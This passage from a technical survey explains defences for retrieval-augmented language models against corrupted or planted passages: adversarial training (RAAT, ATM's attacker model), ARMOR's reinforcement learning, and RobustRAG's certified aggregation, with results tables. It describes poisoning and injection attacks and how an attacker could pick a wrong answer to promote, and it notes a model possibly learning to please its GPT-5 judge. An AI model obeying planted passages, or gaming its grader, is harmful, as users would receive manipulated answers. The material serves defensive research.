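At each step, RAAT's loss depends on only two of the four versions. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, tested a penalty that uses all of them. They call it invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the name of an approach to learning representations that stay stable when the data source changes. The formula is in fact that of V-REx, a related method that penalises differences in loss directly. If $R_e$ is the average loss under retrieval condition $e$, such as golden passages, ordinary search results or noisy ones, training minimises

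$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on even performance and less on the average. With the four losses from the earlier example, the sum is 3.8, the mean 0.95 and the variance 0.2025, so with $\beta = 1$ the objective is 4.0025. The weights on the four gradients differ clearly from RAAT's:

| Loss | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
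|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight under RAAT | −0.24 | 0 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Weight under the variance penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 0.725 | 0.875 | 1.075 | 1.325 |

The variance penalty gives the harder conditions more weight but still trains on all of them. In this example, the easiest condition would receive a negative weight only if $\beta$ exceeded about 3.6. RAAT compares versions of a single question, while the variance penalty compares averages over many questions and so can miss a question on which one kind of passage is especially harmful.

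Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat with the variance penalty and with RAAT, and tested each model on the top five search results for questions from four datasets. The variance penalty averaged 46.7 EM and RAAT 40.6, while training on only the top search result gave 41.7. Much of the variance penalty's lead came from WebQuestions, which had only 278 test questions. It scored 54.0 there, compared with 41.7 for the top-result model. On Natural Questions, RAAT scored higher than the variance penalty, 42.9 to 41.0. With the more capable Llama-3-8B, neither method matched training on only the top result.

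RAAT thus had no overall advantage with ordinary search results, despite its large lead on RAG-Bench. Similarly, RetRobust's mixture helped mainly against the random passages it had included in training.

### An attacker that learns alongside the model

RAAT can choose only among passages its designers prepared. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) removes this limit by adding a second language model, the attacker. The attacker learns to write misleading passages while the answering model, the generator, learns to withstand them. The generator was Llama-2-7B-chat, and the attacker was a Mistral model of the same size.

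The researchers first fine-tuned the generator on ordinary retrieval examples. They added examples with one document or none, and others that required the model to extract the document with the answer. They then repeated the following steps for up to three rounds:

1. The attacker writes several false passages for each question, modelled on its search results.
2. The generator measures how much each passage interferes with the correct answer.
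3. Training makes the attacker more likely to write passages like the most harmful one and less likely to write passages like the least harmful one.
4. The updated attacker writes new passages, which the researchers mix with the search results in random order. The generator trains to give the correct answer anyway.

The measure of harm is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If one false passage leaves each token of "Steve Burton" with a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If another lowers each probability to 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and the attacker learns to write more passages like the second.

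Let $D$ be the original documents and $D'$ the shuffled list with the false passages. The generator minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1}, q, D') + \alpha \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(\cdot \mid a_{1:t-1}, q, D)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid a_{1:t-1}, q, D')\big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the correct answer. The second penalises the generator if the attack changes its predictions. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. RAAT's penalty has a similar purpose but compares only the losses, not the full predictions.

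For testing, Zhu and colleagues gave each model five retrieved documents and five false ones written by Mixtral-8x7B, which had not taken part in training. The scores are EM:

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetRobust (13B) | 47.26 | 58.39 | 38.05 |
| RAAT (7B) | 48.06 | 60.64 | 45.08 |
| ATM before the adversarial rounds (7B) | 46.26 | 57.81 | 44.93 |
| ATM after one round | 49.53 | 57.83 | 46.51 |
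| ATM after two rounds | 54.21 | 59.77 | 47.28 |
| ATM after three rounds | 53.74 | 58.15 | 47.35 |

Two rounds added 8.0 points on Natural Questions but only about 2 on each of the other datasets. A third round brought no clear benefit. On TriviaQA, RAAT still scored slightly higher than ATM on EM, but ATM scored higher on F1.

The attacker's passages became more harmful from round to round, as measured by the generator's loss on them. But training on these passages alone improved the generator only slightly. When Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the KL term, three rounds raised the Natural Questions score only from 46.26 to 48.06. With the default $\alpha$ of 0.2, the score reached 54.21 after two rounds. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, it fell below its starting point. The model evidently needs to learn both to give the correct answer and to keep its answer the same when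 false passages appear.

Shuffling the passages also contributed. After one round, F1 on Natural Questions was 58.9 with the full attack, 56.7 without shuffling and 54.4 without false passages. Retrievers tend to put the best passages first, so a model trained on unshuffled lists can rely partly on a passage's position.

### ARMOR: choosing which skill to train

A passage can mislead a model at several points in a multi-step question. *ARMOR* uses the question of when Ole Rynning's father was born as an example. The model must first identify the father, Jens Rynning, and then find his date of birth, 30 May 1778. A competing method retrieved the right passages but answered 4 April 1809, the son's date of birth. As with the Gerhardt passage, the text was true but concerned the wrong person.

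ARMOR divides resistance to such errors into three sub-tasks and trains one at a time. Unlike RAAT, it does not select harder passages. In a warm-up stage, the model trains on about 5,000 worked solutions and learns to break a question into steps, decide whether to search, label the documents and answer. Reinforcement learning on about 8,600 more questions then rewards good behaviour on each sub-task.

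In knowledge boundary perception, the model decides whether it needs to search. The reward depends on whether its answer without retrieval would be correct:

| Answer without retrieval | Model searches | Model does not search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Correct | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If $p$ is the probability that the model's own answer is correct, searching earns an average reward of $1 - 1.5p$ and not searching earns $1.5p - 1$. The two are equal at $p = 2/3$, so searching earns more when $p$ is lower.

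Retrieval verification requires the model to label each document as golden, inconsequential (related but not needed) or irrelevant. The reward depends on the margin $m$ between the probability of the correct label and that of its strongest competitor:

$$r = \tanh(6m)$$

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and the next most likely label 0.3, the margin is 0.2 and the reward is 0.83. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, the margin is 0.05 and the reward is 0.29. A right-or-wrong reward would be the same in both cases, and according to the paper, such rewards often make training unstable.

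The third sub-task, robust reasoning, covers the intermediate and final answers. GPT-5 rates each answer from 0 to 5, and a linear formula converts the rating to a reward between −1 and 1.

### The scheduler and the comparison of answers

In each of 857 training rounds, a scheduler picks one sub-task at random, with probabilities that depend on recent progress. Let $w(\tau)$ be the weight of sub-task $\tau$. The probability of choosing it is

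$$p(\tau) = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} w(\tau')} + \frac{\gamma}{3}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets a minimum probability for every sub-task. With three sub-tasks and 857 rounds, the paper's formula gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.166, so no sub-task's probability falls below 5.5%.

After each round, the system measures the reward for the chosen sub-task on validation questions and compares it with the previous best. The absolute difference is the "learning progress". A large difference raises the weight of the sub-task, and the system divides the difference by $p(\tau)$ so that rarely chosen sub-tasks are not at a disadvantage. A sub-task gains weight whether performance improves or falls, which should help the model recover a skill it is forgetting. However, random fluctuations in the validation score also count as progress.

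For Qwen-3-1.7B, the scheduler at first favoured training the decision to search, then shifted towards training document labelling after about 300 rounds. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probability of training the search decision kept rising.

ARMOR also changes how reinforcement learning compares answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, compares each answer with others to the same question. This works poorly when the model can only choose between searching and not searching. If all attempts at a question make the same choice, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. ARMOR instead compares each reward $r$ with the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch:

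$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(\text{batch})}{\text{std}(\text{batch})}$$

Suppose both attempts at one question earn a reward of 1 and both attempts at another earn −1. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero. ARMOR gives the first two an advantage of 1 and the others −1, so training reinforces the good choice and discourages the bad one.

Comparing answers to different questions has a drawback, because the best possible reward can differ between questions. Suppose a batch has ten questions, eight of which require a search, and the model always decides correctly whether to search. It earns 1 on those eight and 0.5 on the two it can answer without searching. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the correct decision not to search has an advantage of −2. Training would discourage that decision, and a model could learn to search more often than intended.

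### Results and ablations

The experiments used 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two multi-step datasets, for training and testing, and HotpotQA for testing only. The researchers expanded the first two datasets with intermediate steps and paraphrased documents. Even without added noise, only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for the original questions were golden. The table gives average correctness over the three datasets, as judged by GPT-5:

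| Method | Qwen-3-0.6B | Qwen-3-1.7B | Qwen-3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 28.0 | 38.9 | 49.6 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Best competing method | 40.7 | 49.2 | 58.4 | 39.9 | 52.1 |
| ARMOR, warm-up only | 41.0 | 52.2 | 48.4 | 46.7 | 49.6 |
| ARMOR | 57.2 | 63.9 | 62.6 | 51.6 | 62.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores by 5 to 16 points over the warm-up alone. In the Qwen family, ARMOR's lead over the best competing method fell from 16.6 points for the smallest model to 4.2 for the largest. The lead was also smaller on HotpotQA, the dataset not used in training. It was 2.3 points for Qwen-3-1.7B, and Qwen-3-4B trained with ARMOR scored slightly below a competing method that alternates reasoning with searches and needs no additional training.

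In a controlled test with five documents per search, *ARMOR* reports 69% correctness when four of the five were noise. When all five were noise, the model did about as well as when it answered directly, and often better. This all-noise test matches the second part of the robustness definition more closely than any of the RAAT experiments, which always supplied a golden passage.

Some comparisons are uneven. The two competing reinforcement-learning methods started from the original models, without the warm-up, because ARMOR's answer format conflicted with theirs. GPT-5 both supplied the training rewards for answers and graded the final results, so the model may have learned to suit that judge. A check against human ratings found similar average scores. The other metrics contain at least one error. For Qwen-3-1.7B on HotpotQA, the reported EM of 58.00 is higher than the F1 of 54.86, which is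 impossible because every exact match has an F1 of 1.

The ablations, all with Qwen-3-1.7B, give the average correctness for each change:

| Version | Average correctness |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.9 |
| Comparison within each question | 54.5 |
| Warm-up only | 52.2 |
| Standard reinforcement learning on final outcomes | 52.1 |
| Sub-tasks in random order | 48.1 |
| Rewards for final outcomes only | 41.1 |
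| Sub-tasks in a fixed sequence | 33.5 |

According to these figures, standard reinforcement learning gained nothing over the warm-up, and three of the variants did worse than no reinforcement learning. The fixed sequence did the most damage, which the paper attributes to the model forgetting earlier skills while it trained on later ones. Choosing the order by measured progress scored 15.8 points higher than choosing it at random. That is a surprisingly large effect for reordering the same three sub-tasks, and it would be worth confirming with other models.

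Batch-wide comparison seems to help only in combination with the scheduler. With the scheduler, adding batch-wide comparison raised the score from 54.5 to 63.9. But the version that kept batch-wide comparison and rewarded only final outcomes scored 11 points lower than standard reinforcement learning, which does not use batch-wide comparison. This is possibly because final outcomes depend heavily on the difficulty of the question, and batch-wide comparison does not remove that effect.

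The Knowledgeable-R1 results depended on how training rewarded answers from memory, which also suggests that reward design matters more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

### Noise outside the training set

Adaptive choice reduces the work of tuning a mixture and focuses training on the model's current weaknesses, but it adds computation to each step. Its benefits against unfamiliar noise are less predictable. RAAT led RetRobust by 11.4 points on RAG-Bench, where all three kinds of noise matched RAAT's training. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, which used false passages written by a language model, RAAT's average lead was 3.4 points. RetRobust had the larger base model in those tests, which may partly explain the smaller lead.

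ATM's own gains also varied with the author of the false passages. The table shows how many EM points two adversarial rounds added for each author:

| Model that wrote the false test passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

Every entry is positive, so some of the resistance carries over to passages from models that ATM never trained against. But accuracy can still fall sharply. After two rounds, ATM scored 54.2 on Natural Questions with false passages from Mixtral-8x7B and 44.1 with those from Llama-3-70B. RetRobust scored 49.1 with the Llama-3-70B passages, although its training had included no deliberately false passages.

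Performance on a new dataset is just as hard to predict from the training results. On PopQA, which was not used to train ATM, the model scored 42.1 after one round, 37.6 after two and 40.2 after three. A developer who chose the two-round version for its results on Natural Questions would have lost 4.5 points on PopQA compared with the one-round version.

These methods cannot provide a guarantee because they train on particular examples, whereas a certificate has to cover every passage an attacker could write. If RAAT's versions are among the inputs that an attacker could produce, then for any given question

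$$\max_{x' \in \{\text{four versions}\}} \mathcal{L}'(x') \;\le\; \sup_{x' \in \mathcal{A}} \mathcal{L}'(x')$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all such inputs and $\sup$ denotes the worst case over that set. Training lowers the left side, but this puts no upper limit on the right side. ATM searches more of $\mathcal{A}$, because its attacker writes new text, but it still covers only what one 7-billion-parameter model happens to produce. If that attacker stops finding harmful passages, a different one may still find some.

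## RobustRAG: an answer procedure with a provable guarantee

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues presented in 2024 at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, can give the guarantee that adversarial training cannot. The guarantee comes from how the system queries the model and combines the results, so it requires no change to the model's weights.

### Isolate, then aggregate

RobustRAG answers a question in three steps:

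1. The system divides the $k$ retrieved passages, in ranked order, into groups of $\omega$ passages. This gives $m = \lceil k/\omega \rceil$ groups.
2. The model answers the question once for each group and sees only the passages in that group. If they contain nothing relevant, it answers "I don't know".
3. An aggregation rule combines the separate answers into a final one.

If the attacker controls $k'$ passages, at most $k'$ groups contain a corrupted passage. If each of ten passages is in its own group and one is corrupted, the other nine answers are unaffected. This holds only if the same prompt always produces the same answer, so Xiang and colleagues have the model choose the most probable token at every step.

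An injected passage pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage out of the top ten, but the nine above it remain. A developer who knows the honest search results can therefore compute all but one of the ten separate answers in advance.

The guarantee is the lower bound $\tau$ on the score of the final answer. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all final answers that the attacker could bring about with any text in $k'$ passages, the bound for a question with reference answer $a$ is

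$$\tau = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} M(r, a)$$

RobustRAG's aggregation rules often make $\mathcal{R}$ small enough for a developer to generate every possible final answer and score the worst one. Developers run this certification step on test questions, while a deployed system carries out only the three steps above.

### A majority vote with one corrupted passage

Multiple-choice questions allow the simplest aggregation rule, in which the model's answer from each passage counts as one vote and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for the question of who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, and an attacker has written one of them. If six of the nine honest passages lead the model to choose Steve Burton and three lead it to choose Billy Miller, the attacker can raise Miller's total to four at most, so Burton wins by at least 6 to 4 whatever the planted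 passage contains.

If the honest votes split 5 to 4, the attacker can force a tie, and the certification fails. In general, the winner is certain when its lead over the runner-up among the honest votes exceeds $k'$:

$$v_{\text{winner}} - v_{\text{runner-up}} > k'$$

The following table applies this rule to ten passages when every passage yields a vote for one of two options:

| Corrupted passages | Honest votes | Closest split that certifies the winner |
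|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6–3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6–2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6–1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6–0 |
| 5 | 5 | None |

The winner needs votes from six uncorrupted passages in every row, because six out of ten is a majority regardless of the other votes. As the attacker controls more passages, fewer uncorrupted ones remain, so a larger share of them must agree.

The winner of the vote can be certain and still be wrong. If six uncorrupted passages were out of date and named Miller, the vote would be just as stable, but the score $\tau$ would be 0.

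### Keyword aggregation

Votes are harder to count when the model writes its answers freely. "Steve Burton", "Burton" and "The role belongs to Steve Burton" agree, but a program that compares whole answers would count them as three different answers. Xiang and colleagues therefore count keywords. A language-processing program extracts informative words, such as names, nouns and numbers, from each answer, along with phrases made of consecutive informative words. Each keyword counts only once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it.

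The system discards answers of "I don't know" and keeps every keyword that occurs in at least $\mu$ of the remaining $n$ answers, where

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

For short answers, the default settings are $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$. The model then receives the question and an alphabetical list of the kept keywords, without the passages, and writes the final answer. The list omits the counts, so the model cannot distinguish a keyword that appeared in seven answers from one that appeared in two.

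To certify a question, the developer works out which lists an attacker could produce. Let $n$ now be the number of honest passages that yield an answer, and $e$ the number of corrupted ones that do, which can be anything from 0 to $k'$. The threshold is then $\mu' = \min(\alpha(n+e), \beta)$, and each keyword falls into one of three groups according to its count among the honest answers:

- Always kept: the count is at least $\mu'$. Injected passages can add to a count but cannot reduce it.
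- Never kept: the count is below $\mu' - e$. Even with support from every corrupted passage, the keyword stays below the threshold.
- Attacker-controlled: the count lies between these limits, so the keyword survives only if the attacker supports it.

Suppose all nine honest passages yield an answer to the Jason question, and the corrupted passage does too. The threshold is then $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. Counting only full names, the result might be:

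| Name | Honest answers containing it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Burton | 7 | Always kept |
| Billy Miller | 1 | Attacker-controlled |
| Jason Gerhardt | 1 | Attacker-controlled |
| Any other name | 0 | Never kept |

The attacker can add Miller, Gerhardt, both or neither to the list, but cannot remove Burton or introduce a new name, so there are four possible lists. The developer runs the model on each of them, and the question counts as certified if all four final answers are correct. If the corrupted passage yields "I don't know", only Burton remains on the list, which is one of the four cases.

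The number of lists doubles with each attacker-controlled keyword. Fifteen keywords produce 32,768 lists, and for more than fifteen keywords Xiang and colleagues stop and set $\tau$ to zero.

The thresholds also determine how many honest answers a certificate needs. Corrupted passages alone can give any word a count of $e$, so the threshold must exceed $e$. With the default settings and one corrupted passage, $0.2(n+1)$ exceeds 1 only if at least five honest passages yield an answer. With two corrupted passages out of ten, the threshold is at most 2, so the attacker can add any word to the list. Protection against two corrupted passages therefore requires a larger $\alpha$. The published pseudocode does not explicitly check that the threshold exceeds $e$, so anyone who reimplements it should add that check.

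Higher thresholds also filter out useful words. Xiang and colleagues found that larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ raised certified accuracy but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

### Decoding aggregation

Keywords may be enough to name an actor but not to write a biography, so for longer answers Xiang and colleagues combine the model's predictions as it writes. This requires the probability of every possible next token, which developers can get from open models but often not from commercial ones.

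The system discards passages for which the model would almost certainly answer "I don't know". At each step, it runs the model once for each remaining group of passages, with the answer written so far, and adds up each token's probabilities across the runs. If the highest sum exceeds the second highest by more than a chosen margin $\eta$, the system writes the top token. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose without retrieval. With a positive $\eta$, the system can therefore fall back on the model's memory, as in Yoran and colleagues' method, but it decides this separately for each token.

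The proof uses the fact that a probability lies between 0 and 1, so each corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any token's sum. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two highest sums from the honest passages alone. The gap between them determines what the attacker can do:

| Gap $A - B$ | Next token |
|---|---|
| More than $\eta + k'$ | Always the top token |
| More than $\lvert\eta - k'\rvert$, up to $\eta + k'$ | The top token or the no-retrieval token |
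| More than 0, up to $\eta - k'$ | Always the no-retrieval token |
| Any other value | Possibly a token of the attacker's choice, so certification fails |

For short answers, $\eta$ is zero, and only the first and last rows can apply. Suppose the uncorrupted passages give first-token sums of 6.2 for "Steve" and 1.8 for "Billy". One corrupted passage can raise "Billy" to 2.8 at most, so "Steve" is certain to be chosen. If the sums are 4.1 and 3.4, the attacker can raise "Billy" to 4.4, and certification fails. Certification requires a gap greater than 1 at every token.

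For biographies, Xiang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1 or 4. With $\eta = 1$ and one corrupted passage, a gap of 0.7 falls in the second row. The next token is then either the top token or the one the model predicts from memory, and the certification follows both continuations. Ten such tokens could produce 1,024 different biographies, and $\tau$ is the lowest score among them.

When $\eta$ is at least $k'$, the attacker can never insert a token of their own. The set of possible answers is then finite, but the answers may still be poor, because the certified text may contain many tokens from a model with little information about the person. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a larger $\eta$ sometimes helped on Natural Questions when the attacker controlled more passages, but it did not help on RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about current news. Xiang and colleagues attribute this difference to how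 many questions the model could answer correctly from memory, which was 30% of the Natural Questions sample but only 8% of the RealtimeQA sample.

### Certified and clean accuracy

The main experiments used the top ten Google results for each question, each in its own group, and a single injected passage. Xiang and colleagues tested three models from 2023, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5-turbo, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

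On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, majority voting certified 71.0% of the questions with Mistral, 69.0% with Llama-2 and 69.6% with GPT-3.5. Without an attack, its accuracy was 81.0%, 78.0% and 76.4%, respectively. Ordinary RAG scored 79.0% with Llama-2 and 80.4% with GPT-3.5 under the same conditions, so isolating the passages lowered accuracy by 1 and 4 points. With Mistral, certified accuracy remained above 50% even when the attacker controlled three of the ten passages, so the votes from the uncorrupted passages must have been nearly unanimous for most of these questions.

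The results for short written answers are much lower. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. A model without retrieval reads no passages, so its clean accuracy is also its worst-case accuracy.

| Model | Procedure | RealtimeQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No retrieval | 8.0 / 8.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| | Keyword | 71.0 / 38.0 | 61.0 / 26.0 |
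| | Decoding | 62.0 / 37.0 | 62.0 / 29.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | No retrieval | 2.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| | Ordinary RAG | 61.0 / 0 | 57.0 / 0 |
| | Keyword | 64.0 / 34.0 | 56.0 / 31.0 |
| | Decoding | 61.0 / 31.0 | 53.0 / 36.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No retrieval | 2.0 / 2.0 | 24.6 / 24.6 |
| | Ordinary RAG | 65.4 / 0 | 58.8 / 0 |
| | Keyword | 56.4 / 37.8 | 54.2 / 37.0 |

With the two open models, certified accuracy was 31% to 38% on RealtimeQA and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. Clean accuracy was close to that of ordinary RAG, except that Mistral with decoding aggregation lost 7 points on RealtimeQA and GPT-3.5 lost 9.0 and 4.6 points.

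Mistral's score drops by 10 points under certification on the multiple-choice questions, but by 33 on the short-answer version with keyword aggregation. Both sets come from RealtimeQA, so the honest passages probably agree about equally well in each. Much of the extra loss must therefore come from free wording, which lets answers that agree use different keywords and lets the attacker add stray words.

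On Natural Questions, Mistral's certified accuracy with RobustRAG is 26% to 29%, no better than the 30% it achieves without retrieval. RobustRAG would therefore add nothing there for a developer concerned only with the worst case. But it doubles accuracy when no passages are corrupted, while keeping worst-case accuracy about the same. On RealtimeQA, where the models can answer almost no questions without retrieval, nearly all of the certified accuracy depends on it.

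Each sample contained only 100 questions, because certification requires many runs of the model. At that size, a certified accuracy of 38% has a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points either way, and 71% has a margin of about 9. These margins apply to estimates for other questions of the same kind and don't affect the proofs themselves. Most of the differences between keyword and decoding aggregation are too small to interpret given these margins.

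The lenient scoring rule also weakens the certificate, which guarantees only that the reply contains the right name, even if it also contains a wrong one. The prompt asks for a concise answer, which should make replies that give both less common.

Xiang and colleagues also measured accuracy under two known attacks. On RealtimeQA, the accuracy of ordinary RAG with Mistral fell to 5% and 16%, while keyword aggregation scored 72% under both. The attacker's wrong answer still appeared in 15% of the responses from keyword aggregation. The true worst case lies between the certified 38% and the measured 72%. It may well be close to the lower figure, because the tested attacks promoted a wrong answer chosen in advance, which few honest passages would also suggest. A better-informed attacker would look for a wrong name that an honest passage had already suggested and add the extra count it needed.

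### Biographies and newer models

For long answers, the models wrote biographies of 50 people. GPT-3.5 scored each biography from 0 to 100 against a reference that GPT-4 had written from the person's Wikipedia article. The table again gives clean and certified scores:

| Procedure | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59.4 / 59.4 | 19.6 / 19.6 |
| Ordinary RAG | 78.4 / 0 | 71.8 / 0 |
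| Keyword | 64.8 / 46.6 | 62.2 / 46.4 |
| Decoding, $\eta = 1$ | 71.2 / 45.6 | 70.6 / 38.8 |
| Decoding, $\eta = 4$ | 63.4 / 51.2 | 62.4 / 41.6 |

Decoding aggregation with the smaller $\eta$ comes closest to ordinary RAG when no passages are corrupted. The larger $\eta$ gives a better worst-case score because the model relies more on its memory. For Mistral, however, every certified score is below the 59.4 the model achieves without retrieval.

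The certified scores for $\eta = 1$ are approximate. When an attacker could make RobustRAG produce more than about a thousand different biographies, Xiang and colleagues sometimes scored a random sample of 100 and took the lowest score. The sample may miss the lowest-scoring biography, so 45.6 and 38.8 may overstate the guarantee. All the scores also depend on GPT-3.5 as a judge, though the certification procedure would work equally well with human ratings.

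Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, retested keyword aggregation on more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Three of the paper's six authors had also worked on RobustRAG. They measured accuracy under attack but did not compute certificates. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which carried malicious instructions in the two attack conditions. The first four rows give accuracy in per cent and the last two a judge's score out of 100:

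| Dataset | Procedure | No attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Ordinary RAG | 77.0 | 49.0 | 64.0 |
| | Keyword | 71.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| | Keyword | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Biographies | Ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| | Keyword | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |

Keyword aggregation still resisted attacks as designed, and none lowered its score by more than 3 points. However, it reduced clean accuracy by about 6 points on the two question-answering datasets and 20 on biographies. Shen and colleagues attribute this loss to the information that a list of keywords leaves out. Their comparison does not include decoding aggregation, which Xiang and colleagues designed for long answers. In Xiang and colleagues' own biography tests, it scored 6 to 8 points higher than keyword aggregation when $\eta$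 was 1.

Shen and colleagues also gave the system 50 passages per question from Natural Questions and corrupted up to 40% of them. The accuracy of keyword aggregation collapsed much faster than that of their own method, which discards passages that contradict the majority and has a probabilistic guarantee. The cap $\beta$ on the threshold may partly explain this. With $\beta = 3$, three corrupted passages are enough to add any word to the list, even if the 47 uncorrupted passages support a different answer. A system that reads more passages therefore needs a higher cap.

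### When honest passages are too few

RobustRAG needs more useful uncorrupted passages than corrupted ones, and an uncorrupted passage that yields "I don't know" does not count as useful. If only one of ten search results names the current actor, the correct answer gets one vote, and a single planted passage can produce a tie. This seriously limits RobustRAG on obscure facts, which few web pages mention.

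Clean and certified accuracy both rose as the number of retrieved passages increased from 2 to 20, but the gains were smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked results add less relevant information. If an attacker can place many pages in the top results, the search system has to remove some of them first, which Xiang and colleagues leave to future work.

The guarantee is also weaker if the attacker can rewrite existing passages. Someone who puts up a new website displaces the lowest-ranked result, whereas someone who edits a well-known encyclopedia article may destroy the best one. In a vote, that takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, so a lead of 6 to 4 becomes a tie. Xiang and colleagues computed certificates for both cases with Mistral:

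| Questions | Procedure | One passage injected (%) | One passage rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 71.0 | 59.0 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keyword | 38.0 | 28.0 |
| | Decoding | 37.0 | 23.0 |
| Natural Questions | Keyword | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| | Decoding | 29.0 | 13.0 |

The system answers the same way in both columns, and only the assumption about the attacker differs. Certified accuracy falls most for decoding aggregation, by more than half on Natural Questions.

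### The choice of group size

Putting several passages in each group gives the model more context for each response and usually improves clean accuracy. With three passages per group, decoding aggregation with Mistral recovered the 7 points it had lost on RealtimeQA. But certified accuracy falls as groups grow. Ten passages in groups of up to three form only four groups, and one corrupted passage leaves three uncorrupted groups. For a vote to be certified, all three would have to agree, or two would have to agree while the third abstained, since a 2-to-1 lead is too small. With two groups of five, a single corrupted passage prevents any certificate, and putting all ten passages in one group is ordinary RAG.

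Larger groups also complicate the proof, because an injected passage shifts those below it into different groups. Take six passages in pairs. After the injection, the five highest-ranked honest passages remain, and the certification has to consider three cases:

| Position of the injected passage | Honest pairs that remain |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Passages 2 and 3; passages 4 and 5 |
| 3 or 4 | Passages 1 and 2; passages 4 and 5 |
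| 5 or 6 | Passages 1 and 2; passages 3 and 4 |

The developer certifies each case separately and takes the lowest score, since the attacker may choose the position.

### Questions that need several passages

Isolation prevents the model from combining facts from different groups. For example, to find out where Isabella of Bourbon's father died, the model may need one passage that identifies him and another that describes his death. Neither passage answers the question by itself, so the model could answer "I don't know" for each. Larger groups help only if the two passages are ranked close together.

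Xiang and colleagues restrict RobustRAG to questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting other questions into simple ones and applying the procedure to each, but they don't test this on any of their four datasets. Every step would need its own certificate, because a wrong answer at one step would misdirect the next search, and the attacker could plant passages in the results of each search. If 38% of simple questions were certifiable and the steps were independent, only about 14% of two-step questions would be certifiable at both steps.

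## Other guarantees, and whether training can be certified

RobustRAG's certificate covers the final answer because the proof accounts for every response an attacker could cause. Three later methods act on the retrieved text before the model answers, and their proofs cover only that step. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) limits how far corrupted passages can shift a numerical summary of the search results. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a filter removes every corrupted passage. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the search system returns no corrupted documents.

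| Method | What the proof covers | Assumption about the corrupted text | Final answer covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Lowest possible score of the answer | None, apart from the number of passages | Yes |
| PRA-RAG | Largest possible shift in the summary | None, apart from the number of passages | No |
| RAGSentinel | Only honest passages reach the model | It affects an encoder very differently from honest text | No |
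| RAGPart | The corrupted document stays out of the results | One corrupted fragment in an average is harmless | No |

### PRA-RAG: a limit on the shift

PRA-RAG retrieves $K$ passages and forms every subset of $n$ passages, which gives 56 subsets at the default settings of $K = 8$ and $n = 3$. The system turns each passage into an embedding, a vector that represents its content, and joins the three embeddings of each subset into one long vector. For each long vector, it finds the smallest angle within which more than half of all the long vectors lie, and it picks the subset with the smallest such angle. It then averages the embeddings of the three chosen passages, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and passes this average to the model in place of the text.

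The method requires that most subsets contain no corrupted passage. If $\varepsilon$ passages are corrupted, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

If one of the eight passages is corrupted, 35 of the 56 subsets are still clean, which is enough. With two corrupted passages, only 20 subsets are clean, which is too few, so the default settings protect against only one corrupted passage.

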